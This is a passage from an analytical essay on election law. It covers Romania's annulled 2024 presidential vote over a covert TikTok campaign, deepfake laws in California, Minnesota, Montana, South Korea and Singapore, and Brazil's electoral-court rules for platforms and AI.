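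The tax finding rests on a confidential source, and the agency that ran the campaign disputes part of the story. In SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency says that somebody altered its brief and changed its hashtag without its involvement. Someone may therefore have hijacked a mainstream party's campaign. Even so, officials had presented a campaign that a governing party had apparently paid for as a copy of a Russian operation. The analysts made this error because they recognised a familiar pattern but did not know who was behind it.

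The case for Russian involvement grew later. In spring 2025 VSquare wrote that nobody had yet proved it. That September, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025), the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, blamed a large-scale Russian hybrid war. Radio Romania International's *Romania and the hybrid war* reports that he said some hybrid attacks on Romania use AI. Prosecutors also indicted Georgescu for complicity in attempted actions against the constitutional order. These are accusations, made nine months after the judges cancelled the vote.

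In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether TikTok let people manipulate its recommendation system and how the company handled paid political content (SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024)). TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In February 2026 a Commission spokesman called the company "extremely cooperative" (Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026)). By October the Commission had still not reached a finding (Hodea's *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026)), whereas the Romanian court took two days to reach its conclusion about the same campaign.

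### Could the campaign have decided the result?

The official count gave Georgescu 2,120,401 votes and Ciolacu, in third place, 1,769,760, a gap of 350,641. As a rough illustration, suppose the covert campaign won over one in every 100 voters it reached, which would be a strong result for political advertising, and that these people would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for minor candidates. To account for the gap, the campaign would have had to reach about 35 million voters (350,641 ÷ 0.01), but Romania has 18 million. If it won over three in 100, roughly the largest effect that chatbots had on support for American presidential candidates, it would have had to reach 11.7 million, more than the 9.2 million who cast a valid vote.

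The campaign would have needed fewer votes if it took them directly from Lasconi and Ciolacu. In the split most favourable to the court's case, returning about 233,000 votes to those two would have pushed Georgescu into third place. If the campaign persuaded three in every 100 people it reached, it would still have had to reach 7.8 million people, or five in every six who voted.

These effect sizes probably understate the campaign's effect, because they come from contests between famous candidates. Hardly anyone knew Georgescu in October, and voters who have just discovered a candidate can move much further. If the campaign won over ten of every 100 voters it reached, it would have needed to reach only 3.5 million, which a successful run on TikTok could plausibly do. But much of that effect would come simply from making him known, which every campaign tries to do. Nobody gave the judges the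 information they needed about how much the unlawful part of the campaign had added.

The judges could have made a much better argument from the margin for second place, where Lasconi had beaten Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. If the campaign took that many more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who reached the run-off, even though Georgescu would have come first anyway. At a persuasion rate of one in 100, it would have needed to reach only about 274,000 people who would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu. This argument would have fitted the electoral law's own test if the judges had treated the hidden campaign as fraud. Its drawback is that almost any breach, by any party, might decide a contest that close, so a court that accepted it would have to be ready to annul many narrow elections.

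### The Venice Commission's conditions

The Venice Commission, which also wrote the guidelines on party bans, answered a request from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in January 2025. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out conditions that others can use to judge the Romanian decision, but expressly does not judge it.

A court may annul an election only as a last resort, and only if irregularities could have affected the outcome. The Commission thought that requiring proof of an effect would be too strict, but it did require genuine and objective doubts about the result. Annulling the election must also do less harm than letting a flawed result stand. If a court acts on its own initiative, the law should clearly give it that power for exceptional cases, and the court must explain why it believes the outcome was in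 doubt. The people affected must have a chance to present evidence and arguments. The decision should identify the violations precisely and must not rest solely on classified intelligence.

The Commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's online messages could ever justify annulment, because freedom of expression protects them. Hidden funding and unmarked advertising can justify it if they are serious enough. Success on social media does not by itself show that a candidate broke any rule. Foreign interference can also be a factor, and the Commission accepted that a court may weigh the protection of national sovereignty.

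The Romanian ruling meets some of these conditions. The judges relied on unmarked material and undeclared money, which are legitimate grounds, and Iohannis had published the intelligence. But the judges used a vaguely worded power, and Georgescu complained that they gave him no opportunity to refute the accusations. The two published notes on the TikTok campaign run to five and three pages and mostly state conclusions, so outsiders cannot check them. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, goes too far in saying that the report found violations in Romania, though the reading is understandable.

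The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on these questions. PILA's *ECtHR unanimously rules not to impose any interim measures* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the court refused to suspend the annulment. In March the court published a unanimous decision that Georgescu's complaint was inadmissible. The European Convention's right to free elections protects "the choice of legislature", and Romania's president cannot pass or propose ordinary laws. The right to a fair trial did not apply either, because standing for president is a political right, not a civil one. In a *Q&A* (2025), the court stressed that it had not judged the fairness of the election or the annulment. No international court has, and under this reading of the Convention, voters in most European countries with a directly elected president could not get one to judge the fairness of a presidential election or its annulment.

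### Defenders and critics

Romanian politicians mostly divided according to their interests. Ciolacu, who had lost in the first round, called the annulment "the only correct solution", European Interest reported. The National Liberals thought it necessary, while Georgescu and the far-right parties considered it a judicial coup, according to the Polish think tank PISM (2024). Lasconi, who strongly opposed Georgescu's politics and was about to face him in the run-off, called the ruling illegal. She stood to lose her place in that vote, but her objection still shows that the criticism did not come only from Georgescu's side.

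Radu Cornea gives the fullest legal defence in Verfassungsblog's *Romanian Militant Democracy in Action* (2025). He argues that covert promotion and hidden money had deprived the election of fairness and equal chances, so letting it continue would have damaged the constitutional order. He recalls that Soviet-backed communists took control after a rigged election in 1946. If the judges had waited until after the run-off, they might have had to remove a president-elect, which would have been more dangerous than cancelling the second vote. That risk is the best argument for acting on 6 December, though the argument would have been stronger if the court had asked for the intelligence before confirming the result on 2 December.

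Miles Maftean, in Verfassungsblog's *A Troubling Triumph in Romania* (2024), agrees that the intervention was necessary but thinks it came too late and would deepen distrust. He describes 600,000 bots and €50 million in cryptocurrency. Neither figure appears in the intelligence service's note on TikTok or the interior ministry's note.

The decision to bar Georgescu in March is harder to defend than the annulment. An annulment returns the choice to voters and excludes nobody permanently, and a candidate who benefited from hidden money has to compete again under public scrutiny. That fits Rijpkema's idea of democracy as a system that corrects its own mistakes. Once the electoral bureau had removed Georgescu, his voters could no longer repeat or reconsider their choice. The electoral law disqualified people under 35 and people with certain criminal convictions, and neither rule applied to him.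 The bureau reasoned that by declaring no spending he had breached the duty to defend democracy, which the court had created in the Șoșoacă case. The Venice Commission notes that in most member states a candidate whose violations cause an annulment may stand in the repeat election.

Even Cornea fears that a future court wanting to please the government could easily use the Șoșoacă ruling's broad criteria to keep democratic opponents off the ballot. The Constitutional Court also put EU and NATO membership beyond constitutional change. By Rijpkema's standard that is an error, because a country that leaves an alliance can still hold elections and apply to rejoin.

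### Fixed thresholds or judicial improvisation

In *Digital Militant Democracy* (2026), the legal scholar Michalina Marcia uses the Romanian case to describe a wider change. Her title refers to the efforts of democratic states to defend elections against digital manipulation, disinformation and hybrid interference, including campaigns enhanced by AI. She accepts that online manipulation can undermine free choice and that constitutional law must respond, but she objects to leaving the response to judges who work out the standard as they go. Nobody has settled how many voters a campaign must reach before it becomes a constitutional breach, whether activity months before the vote counts, or whether the rules extend to private messaging groups.

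Marcia grants that it is valuable for judges to be able to improvise against threats that legislators did not foresee. But judges may lack the expertise to tell a coordinated campaign from a spontaneous one, and they can be manipulated. A party that expects to lose could circulate a deepfake of its own candidate to provoke an annulment. A tool that protects an election today can also be misused to silence an opposition later. Marcia wants legislation to define unlawful digital interference, name who may start proceedings and which body decides, and make courts work with electoral and cybersecurity agencies. She also wants it to add digital interference to the quick procedures for correcting false election claims, so that officials can act before the vote.

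Her proposal is sound, but Romania shows that setting a legal threshold is not enough. Its electoral law already had one, and the judges bypassed it by using a general clause of the constitution. A new law would have to make its own procedure the only way to annul an election, and because a constitutional court can override ordinary legislation, that rule may have to go into the constitution. Norway put its rule there in 2022, allowing parliament to order a new election by a two-thirds majority if something extraordinary has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission counts cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns among such events. The rule would not cover a campaign that only persuaded people, but it gives a losing side very little to exploit.

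A second illustration, with invented figures, shows why the threshold for annulment should be very high. Suppose covert campaigns swing one national election in 100, and a country's experts are right nine times in ten, both when an election has been swung and when it has not. In 1,000 elections, ten are swung, and the experts flag nine of them. They also wrongly flag 99 of the 990 clean elections, so only nine of the 108 elections they flag, or one in twelve, were swung.

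Defenders of the Romanian court can fairly argue that this election was more likely than most to have been swung by a covert campaign. A candidate had risen from under 1 per cent in the polls to 23 per cent of the vote in a month and declared no spending, while Russia was interfering in elections in neighbouring Moldova. If covert campaigns swing one in ten elections with features like these, half of the alarms will be right, which is still a poor basis for cancelling nine million votes.

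Detecting more of the swung elections would barely make the alarms more reliable. In the first example, even if the experts caught every swung election, only about one in eleven of their alarms would be right. If they instead wrongly flagged only one clean election in 100, nearly half of their alarms would be right. The best way to reduce false alarms that far is to have people who rely on different sources check the finding, and to hold a hearing where the candidate can contest the evidence. In Romania, either step might have revealed who had paid the influencers. Less drastic measures require less certainty. Officials can order a label on a video after a single alarm, because they can withdraw the order the next day.

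### Trust after the rerun

The court wanted its ruling to restore citizens' confidence in democracy and the state, according to Dobrescu. Romania Insider reported the following September that the annulment had gravely damaged trust in the democratic process, but cited no survey. Voting figures are more mixed.

In early 2025 polls put Georgescu at around 40 per cent, well above his November result. Much of that gain may reflect AUR's decision to support him, since he and AUR's leader, Simion, had taken 37 per cent between them in the annulled round. Simion won 41 per cent in May, about four points more than their combined share. The annulment and the ban did not shrink the far right's support, and may have added a little to it. First-round turnout hardly changed, and turnout in the run-off was the highest for a presidential run-off since 1996. Millions of Romanians evidently still thought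 their vote would count, though fear of the other side winning may have brought out many of them.

The problem that had led to the annulment persisted in the rerun. In *The inauthentic network industry* (2025), the Romanian think tank EFOR counted 600 videos from coordinated inauthentic networks, with over 100 million views in a month. Of these, 270 promoted Simion and 180 promoted Crin Antonescu, the governing parties' candidate. On the day of the run-off, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, alleged that France had asked him to silence conservative Romanian channels, which French intelligence denied. In *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025), DFRLab traced a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts that spread the accusation against Moldova's president.

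Simion conceded defeat, then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election. He alleged French and Moldovan interference and said the grounds were the same as for the December annulment. The judges unanimously rejected the request on 22 May, and Dan took office. Simion's evidence was much weaker than the intelligence agencies' had been. But without a published threshold, the court could not point to a rule that Georgescu's campaign had broken and Dan's had not. Simion's supporters could easily conclude that the judges annul only the elections his side wins.

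AUR won 18 per cent in the parliamentary election of December 2024 and was polling close to 40 by the summer of 2025. The new government was raising taxes and cutting spending at the time, so the annulment explains at most part of that rise. In December 2025 the National Liberals' candidate comfortably beat the AUR-backed candidate for mayor of Bucharest, where the far right has always been weaker than in the rest of the country.

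## Laws against election deepfakes in the United States, South Korea and Singapore

Romania's judges intervened after people had voted, but legislators elsewhere have tried to keep deepfakes of candidates out of the campaign. South Korea passed such legislation in December 2023, California in September 2024 and Singapore a month later. All three are content rules, but they have fared differently. A federal judge has ruled against California's laws, South Korean officials have used theirs to request more than 21,000 deletions, and Singapore's has hardly been tested in public.

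### The Harris parody and California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire online as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advert for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws against election deepfakes.

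The first, AB 2839, applied to people who publish deepfakes. It covered digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for authentic records, if they were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such media could sue for damages. Satirists could publish them only with a disclaimer in large type. The second law, AB 2655, would have made platforms take down deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

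Kohls immediately sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical website The Babylon Bee joined him, and X and the video platform Rumble challenged the law governing platforms. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against both laws in August 2025.

### The free-speech argument

Mendez explained his ruling on the first law in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content by singling out speech about candidates and elections. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one. And it gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than ordinary people. Under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, a state that draws such distinctions must pass strict scrutiny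 by showing that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

California replied that Americans have never had a right to commit fraud or defamation, and that a deepfake resembles both. Mendez disagreed because AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let almost any viewer sue. In a defamation case, by contrast, the person suing must be the one harmed, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. California also could not argue that lies as such lack protection, since the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that even deliberate lies may be protected.

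Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that the state's interest was compelling. California had cited a robocall from January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But the state failed the second requirement because it had not shown that less restrictive options would fail. It could rely on existing law, such as defamation and privacy claims, pay for public education, or pass a narrower statute, either one limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote or one that let only the injured candidate sue.

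This is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test, and a European court might well have reached the same result. The experts disagreed about whether a correction can catch up with a deepfake. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to X's chatbot, Grok, and to Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write beneath posts. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs mainly because the state had the burden of proof, so his ruling is weak evidence that such tools work. He also seems too confident in existing law. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind the Biden robocall in June 2025, although a federal regulator had fined him $6 million.

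### Satire

California argued that the law did not threaten satirists, because nobody would mistake their work for an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter might have believed the Harris video, which the governor had cited as a reason for legislating. When Mendez asked at the final hearing whether the video broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position. If the state could not say whether the video was illegal, a comedian could hardly be expected to know. Mendez found the statute unconstitutionally vague, partly for this reason. He observed that a fake of a candidate promising open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would "harm" her.

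The disclaimer did not solve the problem because it would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and Mendez thought it "would kill the joke". California suggested keeping the disclaimer without the size requirement, but Mendez answered that the state would then be labelling jokes while more harmful forgeries went unlabelled.

His injunction protects only the plaintiffs. California could in theory enforce AB 2839 against someone else, who would then cite his ruling in defence.

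### Platform immunity

The second law failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's decision, so a state that penalises a platform for leaving up a user's deepfake treats it as the publisher. Section 230 overrides any state law that does this. Courthouse News reports that Mendez relied on this argument alone and said he did not need to rule on the constitutional ones.

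The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement only against X and Rumble, though its reasoning applies to every platform. California's appeal was still pending in March 2026. If the ruling stands, states will not be able to require platforms to remove election deepfakes, but Congress could still do so by amending Section 230. Courts would then have to decide the free-speech question that Mendez left open.

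### Minnesota and Montana

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election, if the person sharing it knew or should have known it was fake and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the ban to periods around party conventions and early voting, and required state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit the nomination or office.

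Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton 2026), a federal appeals court held that Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, because a reasonable person might believe the unlabelled copy, and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic. But she had voted for the law herself and waited sixteen months to sue, so the court refused to suspend the law. It did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

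On that reading, the same video was lawful on Kohls's page and arguably criminal on Franson's. Minnesota's law protects satire better than California's did, because a plain label is enough. But it doesn't protect a joke that other people share without the label, which is how most people see jokes online.

One of Minnesota's two experts had argued that free speech is no remedy for deepfakes. His declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded the declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. X is challenging the law in a separate case. In December 2025, a judge ruled that X had no standing to raise Section 230, FindLaw reports. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that the offence requires an intent to affect an election, and X had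 suggested in its own court papers that it does not care why its users post deepfakes. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss X's amended case as well. Minnesota's ban therefore remains in force, and no court has yet decided the main question about it.

A label requirement is milder than a ban, but courts may block it too. Montana required disclaimers on negative political adverts with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its adverts (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Ambarian (2026),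 in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, noted that voters might see more AI adverts in the following weeks. A rule confined to negative adverts has the same defect that Mendez found in AB 2839. A rule for all AI-made adverts would avoid that defect, though Mendez held that compelled disclosure faces strict scrutiny anyway.

According to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the United States went into those elections with no federal rules on AI in campaigns and no consensus among the states. Current American law leaves room for narrow statutes about voting procedures and for lawsuits by candidates harmed by deepfakes.

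### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea's election law bans anyone from making, editing or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. Before that period, people may use it if they label it as AI-generated. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000).

The ban followed the misuse of an AI avatar in 2022. Yoon Suk Yeol's presidential campaign had openly used an avatar of him, with success among young voters. A few months later, some of his party's local candidates used such an avatar in fake videos of him endorsing them, and the National Election Commission had little power to act. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), a parliamentary committee first leaned towards allowing AI material with labels, but changed course after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake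 videos are hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The 90 days matched an existing rule on when lawmakers may publish reports of their own activities, so the length was not based on evidence about how long a deepfake does harm.

Difficulty of definition is an odd reason to choose a ban over a label, since a ban needs a definition more. But the Korean rule has one clear advantage over California's in that it treats flattering and hostile fakes alike. In February 2026, the commission made its first complaint to the police under the deepfake provisions, about a man who wanted to be mayor of a district in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report in which *TIME* named him as the right person to lead the district. He withdrew from the race two weeks later.

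The commission mostly asks for posts to be taken down. It requested 388 deletions in the 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The 2025 campaign lasted only 60 days because it followed Yoon's removal from office. A week before the June 2026 local elections, the commission had made 10,319 requests (Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*). Better and cheaper AI tools probably explain most of the jump after 2024. The commission has also been searching more actively, with a 440-member team on false information and a detection program called Aegis.

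Punishment is rare by comparison. By the day before the 2024 vote, the commission had issued one warning and two compliance requests over deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*. If the February 2026 complaint was the first, the 10,510 posts of 2025 led to no criminal complaints. By 20 May 2026 the commission had made two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, and issued 32 warnings. The Korean press gives much larger figures, but these include other offences. Police had caught 921 people for false propaganda of every kind by late May, and the 4,191 in Edaily's *후보 때리고, 조작영상으로 선거운동…선거사범 4191명 단속* (2026) include people who attacked candidates.

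Officials cannot see into group chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and foreign platforms are slow to remove posts. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that the election commission detected 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds between 2022 and 2025, of which 11,105 remained online despite deletion requests. That is about 4 per cent, so the requests usually work eventually, but these figures don't show how many posts were removed before people voted.

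### Singapore's removal orders

Singapore's Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act of October 2024 applies for a much shorter time, from the formal calling of an election until the polls close, which was 18 days in 2025. During this time nobody may publish online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban covers fakes made by any method, including conventional splicing, and it covers flattering ones too. It exempts cartoons, cosmetic touch-ups, private messages and news reports.

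A candidate can ask the Returning Officer, who runs the election, to review such a video, and must sign a declaration that it is false. A candidate who lies in the declaration risks a fine or the loss of the seat. The Returning Officer can order the person who posted the video, the platform or an internet provider to remove or block it. A platform that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and an individual who refuses faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in jail, or both.

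The declaration is the best idea in any of these laws, because it deters candidates from using the procedure to disown real recordings.

The removals that made news in Singapore's May 2025 election relied on an older rule that bars foreigners from online election advertising, not on the deepfake law. A week before the vote, the authorities told Meta to block Facebook posts by foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians, whom they accused of trying to influence voters along religious lines. The governing People's Action Party won 87 of the 97 seats, and probably would have done so under any rule on deepfakes.

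### Should an official decide what voters see?

The obvious objection to Singapore's law is that the official who decides which videos voters may watch during a campaign has strong reasons to please the government. The government appoints this official, the Returning Officer, whose department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the same party has governed since 1959.

Defenders can answer that the official has to settle a question of fact, whether the candidate said these words, and that the candidate knows the answer and swears to it. This is far less political than asking whether a party endangers democracy, and the law protects opposition candidates on the same terms. The answer works well for a cloned voice reading an invented script. It works less well for edited footage, where the dispute is often whether a cut changed the meaning of something the candidate did say. South Korea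 had such a case in February 2024, weeks before an election, when a crude satirical video spliced President Yoon Suk Yeol's speeches so that he seemed to confess to ruining the country. Police asked the online content regulator to have the video blocked, and it agreed, under a different law from the deepfake ban.

In Singapore, a platform that faces a million-dollar fine for leaving a video up, and none for taking it down, is also unlikely to contest the Returning Officer's orders. The law applies only for a short period, which limits the damage, but voters pay most attention during that period.

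South Korea's commission is more independent on paper, since the president, parliament and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members. But independence protects an election only if people believe in it. In the June 2026 elections, twelve polling stations in Seoul ran out of ballots, and hundreds of people protested (*Ballot shortages damage public trust in June 3 local elections*, Park, 2026). In October a special counsel said that officials had falsified turnout entries at 30 local commissions (*Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions*, Yoon, 2026). Neither problem involved deepfakes, but a voter whose post is removed now has more reason to suspect the officials who requested its removal.

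### Do labels change what people believe?

Experiments suggest that labels reduce belief in content, even when it is true. In a 2025 study, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with different labels. Every label made people less likely to believe the claim in the post, but labels that said only that AI had made the content did little to reduce people's willingness to share or react to it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false.

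A label about how a video was made is a poor substitute for one about whether it is true, because it reduces belief in truthful material and does not eliminate belief in forgeries. The earlier experiments on warnings and forged videos support the same conclusion.

Bans are harder to study because a national ban leaves no comparable voters outside it. South Korea's deletion figures measure enforcement, and nobody has shown how the deleted posts would have affected votes.

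| | Scope | Speed | Satire | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with removal (South Korea, Singapore) | Realistic fakes in a set period | Fast on public platforms, slow or impossible in private chats | No general exemption for realistic satire | An election commission or a government official |
| Criminal ban (Minnesota) | Fakes shared knowingly, to affect a vote | Months, after a trial | Lawful while the label stays on | Prosecutors and courts |
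| Label (Montana, South Korea before the 90 days) | Fakes whose makers obey | Immediate | Allowed, at some cost to the joke | The maker, then a court |
| Fast correction | Fakes that somebody notices | Hours, if people see it | Untouched | Anyone, including rival candidates |

The makers of the most harmful fakes will not label them. A law that relies on makers to label their fakes therefore mostly burdens satirists and honest campaigns, unless platforms can detect fakes and add labels themselves.

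### What the laws cost

Except for Minnesota's forfeiture rule, these laws exclude fewer people than a party ban does, because taking down a video doesn't deprive anyone of a vote. Minnesota's rule could remove an elected legislator over a video that the legislator should have known was fake, a penalty out of proportion to any effect of deepfakes that researchers have measured. AI makes campaigning cheaper, a point some South Korean politicians have made in complaints, so South Korea's ban on openly synthetic material helps candidates who can afford film crews.

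Mistaken deletion requests are the main problem in South Korea. By 20 May the commission had requested 8,832 deletions and found 35 cases serious enough for a warning or stronger action, about one in 250. Some of the other posts may have been harmful but made by people it could not identify. But one image that caused a national stir in May showed only a man from behind, apparently the politician Cho Kuk, carrying his shopping through a market. People also often ask the commission why it is interfering with posts they made as fans.

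Newsom's laws caused the only clear case of backlash. When he signed them, Musk reposted the Harris video and told his followers that California had made parody illegal. The repost brought the video another audience, although the state had meant to limit its reach.

How easily these laws can be misused depends on who can start the process. California's AB 2839 let any viewer sue, which would have allowed activists to overwhelm an opponent with lawsuits. Singapore gives the decision to an official who answers to the government. South Korea's system is harder to misuse than either, but it lets one body both find the violation and request the removal, usually before a judge reviews it.

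A better law would keep Singapore's signed declaration but let a panel that includes the opposition's nominees make the decision. A candidate would swear that a recording is false, and the panel would rule on the claim and publish any correction within hours. Platforms would leave the video up and show the correction to people who had seen it. In the United States, platforms would have to do this voluntarily, but an official body can always publish its own correction, because that restricts nobody's speech. Satirists could keep their videos up, and perhaps fewer viewers would mistake them for real recordings.

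Corrections will not reach everyone, and a forgery released the night before a vote may mislead voters before a correction appears. Removal is easiest to justify for fakes that give the wrong date, place or method of voting, as Mendez's list of narrower measures implies. Officials can check these claims against a published rule in minutes, and a voter who believes one may lose the chance to vote.

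## Rules for platforms in Brazil, the European Union and Taiwan

South Korean and Singaporean officials deal with forged videos one at a time, but platforms largely determine how many people see a video before anyone complains. Brazil and the European Union have therefore imposed duties on platforms. Brazil's electoral judges order them to remove material and fine them for delay, while the EU requires them to find and reduce risks to elections. Taiwan, which faces a steady stream of Chinese propaganda, has relied mostly on volunteer fact-checkers, and some of its lawyers now want stronger rules.

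### Brazil after the attempted coup

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges the disputes that follow. Its powers over online speech grew quickly in response to Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right president who claimed for years, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were unreliable. After he narrowly lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022, people around him plotted to keep him in power. Police later found a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes. On 8 January 2023 thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. A Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of the attempted coup in September 2025 and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

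Brazilian judges could therefore point out that people had organised online around a false claim and tried to overturn an election, whereas Romania's judges had no comparable event to cite.

Moraes handled much of the response. In 2019 the Supreme Court's president opened an inquiry into threats and false claims against the court without a request from prosecutors, and picked Moraes to lead it instead of drawing a judge by lot. The full court approved the inquiry in 2020 by ten votes to one. Moraes used it and related inquiries to order platforms to block accounts, often in secret, and from August 2022 to June 2024 he was also president of the TSE. In August 2024 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published messages in which his Supreme Court staff informally asked the TSE's disinformation unit for reports on particular people, for use in the inquiry. His office said the requests followed proper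 procedure and were on record. Moraes later served as a judge in the trial of men accused of plotting to kill him.

Moraes's defenders reply that the danger was real and that nobody else was acting. Augusto Aras, the prosecutor general whom Bolsonaro had appointed, showed little interest in pursuing him. Other Supreme Court judges reviewed Moraes's main decisions and mostly upheld them, and Aras's successor brought the charges in the coup case. The inaction of others explains why the court began the inquiry itself, but not why one judge kept it after Aras had left office and the coup had failed. When the same judge chooses whom to investigate, commissions the evidence and rules on it, nobody else can catch his errors until an appeal, and the judges who hear that appeal are targets of the same attacks.

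The dispute with X peaked in August 2024. Moraes had ordered the company to block several accounts, including a senator's. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left it without the legal representative Brazilian law requires. On 30 August Moraes suspended X across the country and threatened fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached it through a VPN, software that hides a user's location. A five-judge panel upheld the suspension unanimously. X then blocked the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative. It became available again in Brazil on 8 October, two days after the first round of local elections.

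A state may insist that a company obey its courts, and Moraes could argue that milder measures had failed, since he had already tried fines and frozen the accounts of Starlink, another company that Elon Musk controls. But some 20 million people lost a place to argue about politics for the last five weeks of a campaign because of a dispute over a handful of accounts. The threat to VPN users is even harder to justify, because it threatened to punish people for reading and writing mostly lawful material.

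### From labels to lost mandates

The TSE wrote its first AI rules for those same local elections. It required campaigns to label synthetic material and banned deepfakes that favour or harm a candidate. Under the rules, breaking the ban counts as abuse of power and leads to the loss of the candidacy or, after the vote, of the office.

Judges have been more lenient in practice. On 8 May 2026 the TSE unanimously upheld a fine against Evandro Leitão, elected mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, over a TikTok video in which international public figures seemed to endorse him. It treated the breach as "objective", meaning that liability did not depend on intent. If the judges had also applied the heavier penalty, they would have cancelled more than 700,000 votes over a video that presumably persuaded few people. That penalty has the same fault as Minnesota's forfeiture rule, on a larger scale.

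For the 2026 general election the court went further. In March it voted unanimously to ban the publication of new AI-made material showing a candidate or other public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it (Richter 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). This short period fits the evidence about last-minute forgeries better than South Korea's 90 days, and this ban, too, covers flattering fakes.

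A more troubling part of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) says that a judge may reverse the burden of proof where manipulation is too hard to prove. The person who published the material then has to show how they used AI and that the information is true. A citizen with a genuine recording of a corrupt mayor could have to prove that it is real. Singapore's signed declaration puts the burden on the candidate instead.

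The resolution also requires platforms to remove some posts without a court order, including claims that discredit the voting machines without technical proof and posts that encourage the "subversion" of the constitutional order. Platforms must give the user a reason and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. After 2022, Brazilians have good reason to fear lies about voting machines. But someone who notices a real fault may have no technical proof at first, and "subversion" is vague enough to cover a call for a new constitution.

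AI companies may not let their chatbots rank or recommend candidates, even when a user asks. This ban goes further than the evidence supports, because nothing is hidden when a chatbot openly answers a voter's question.

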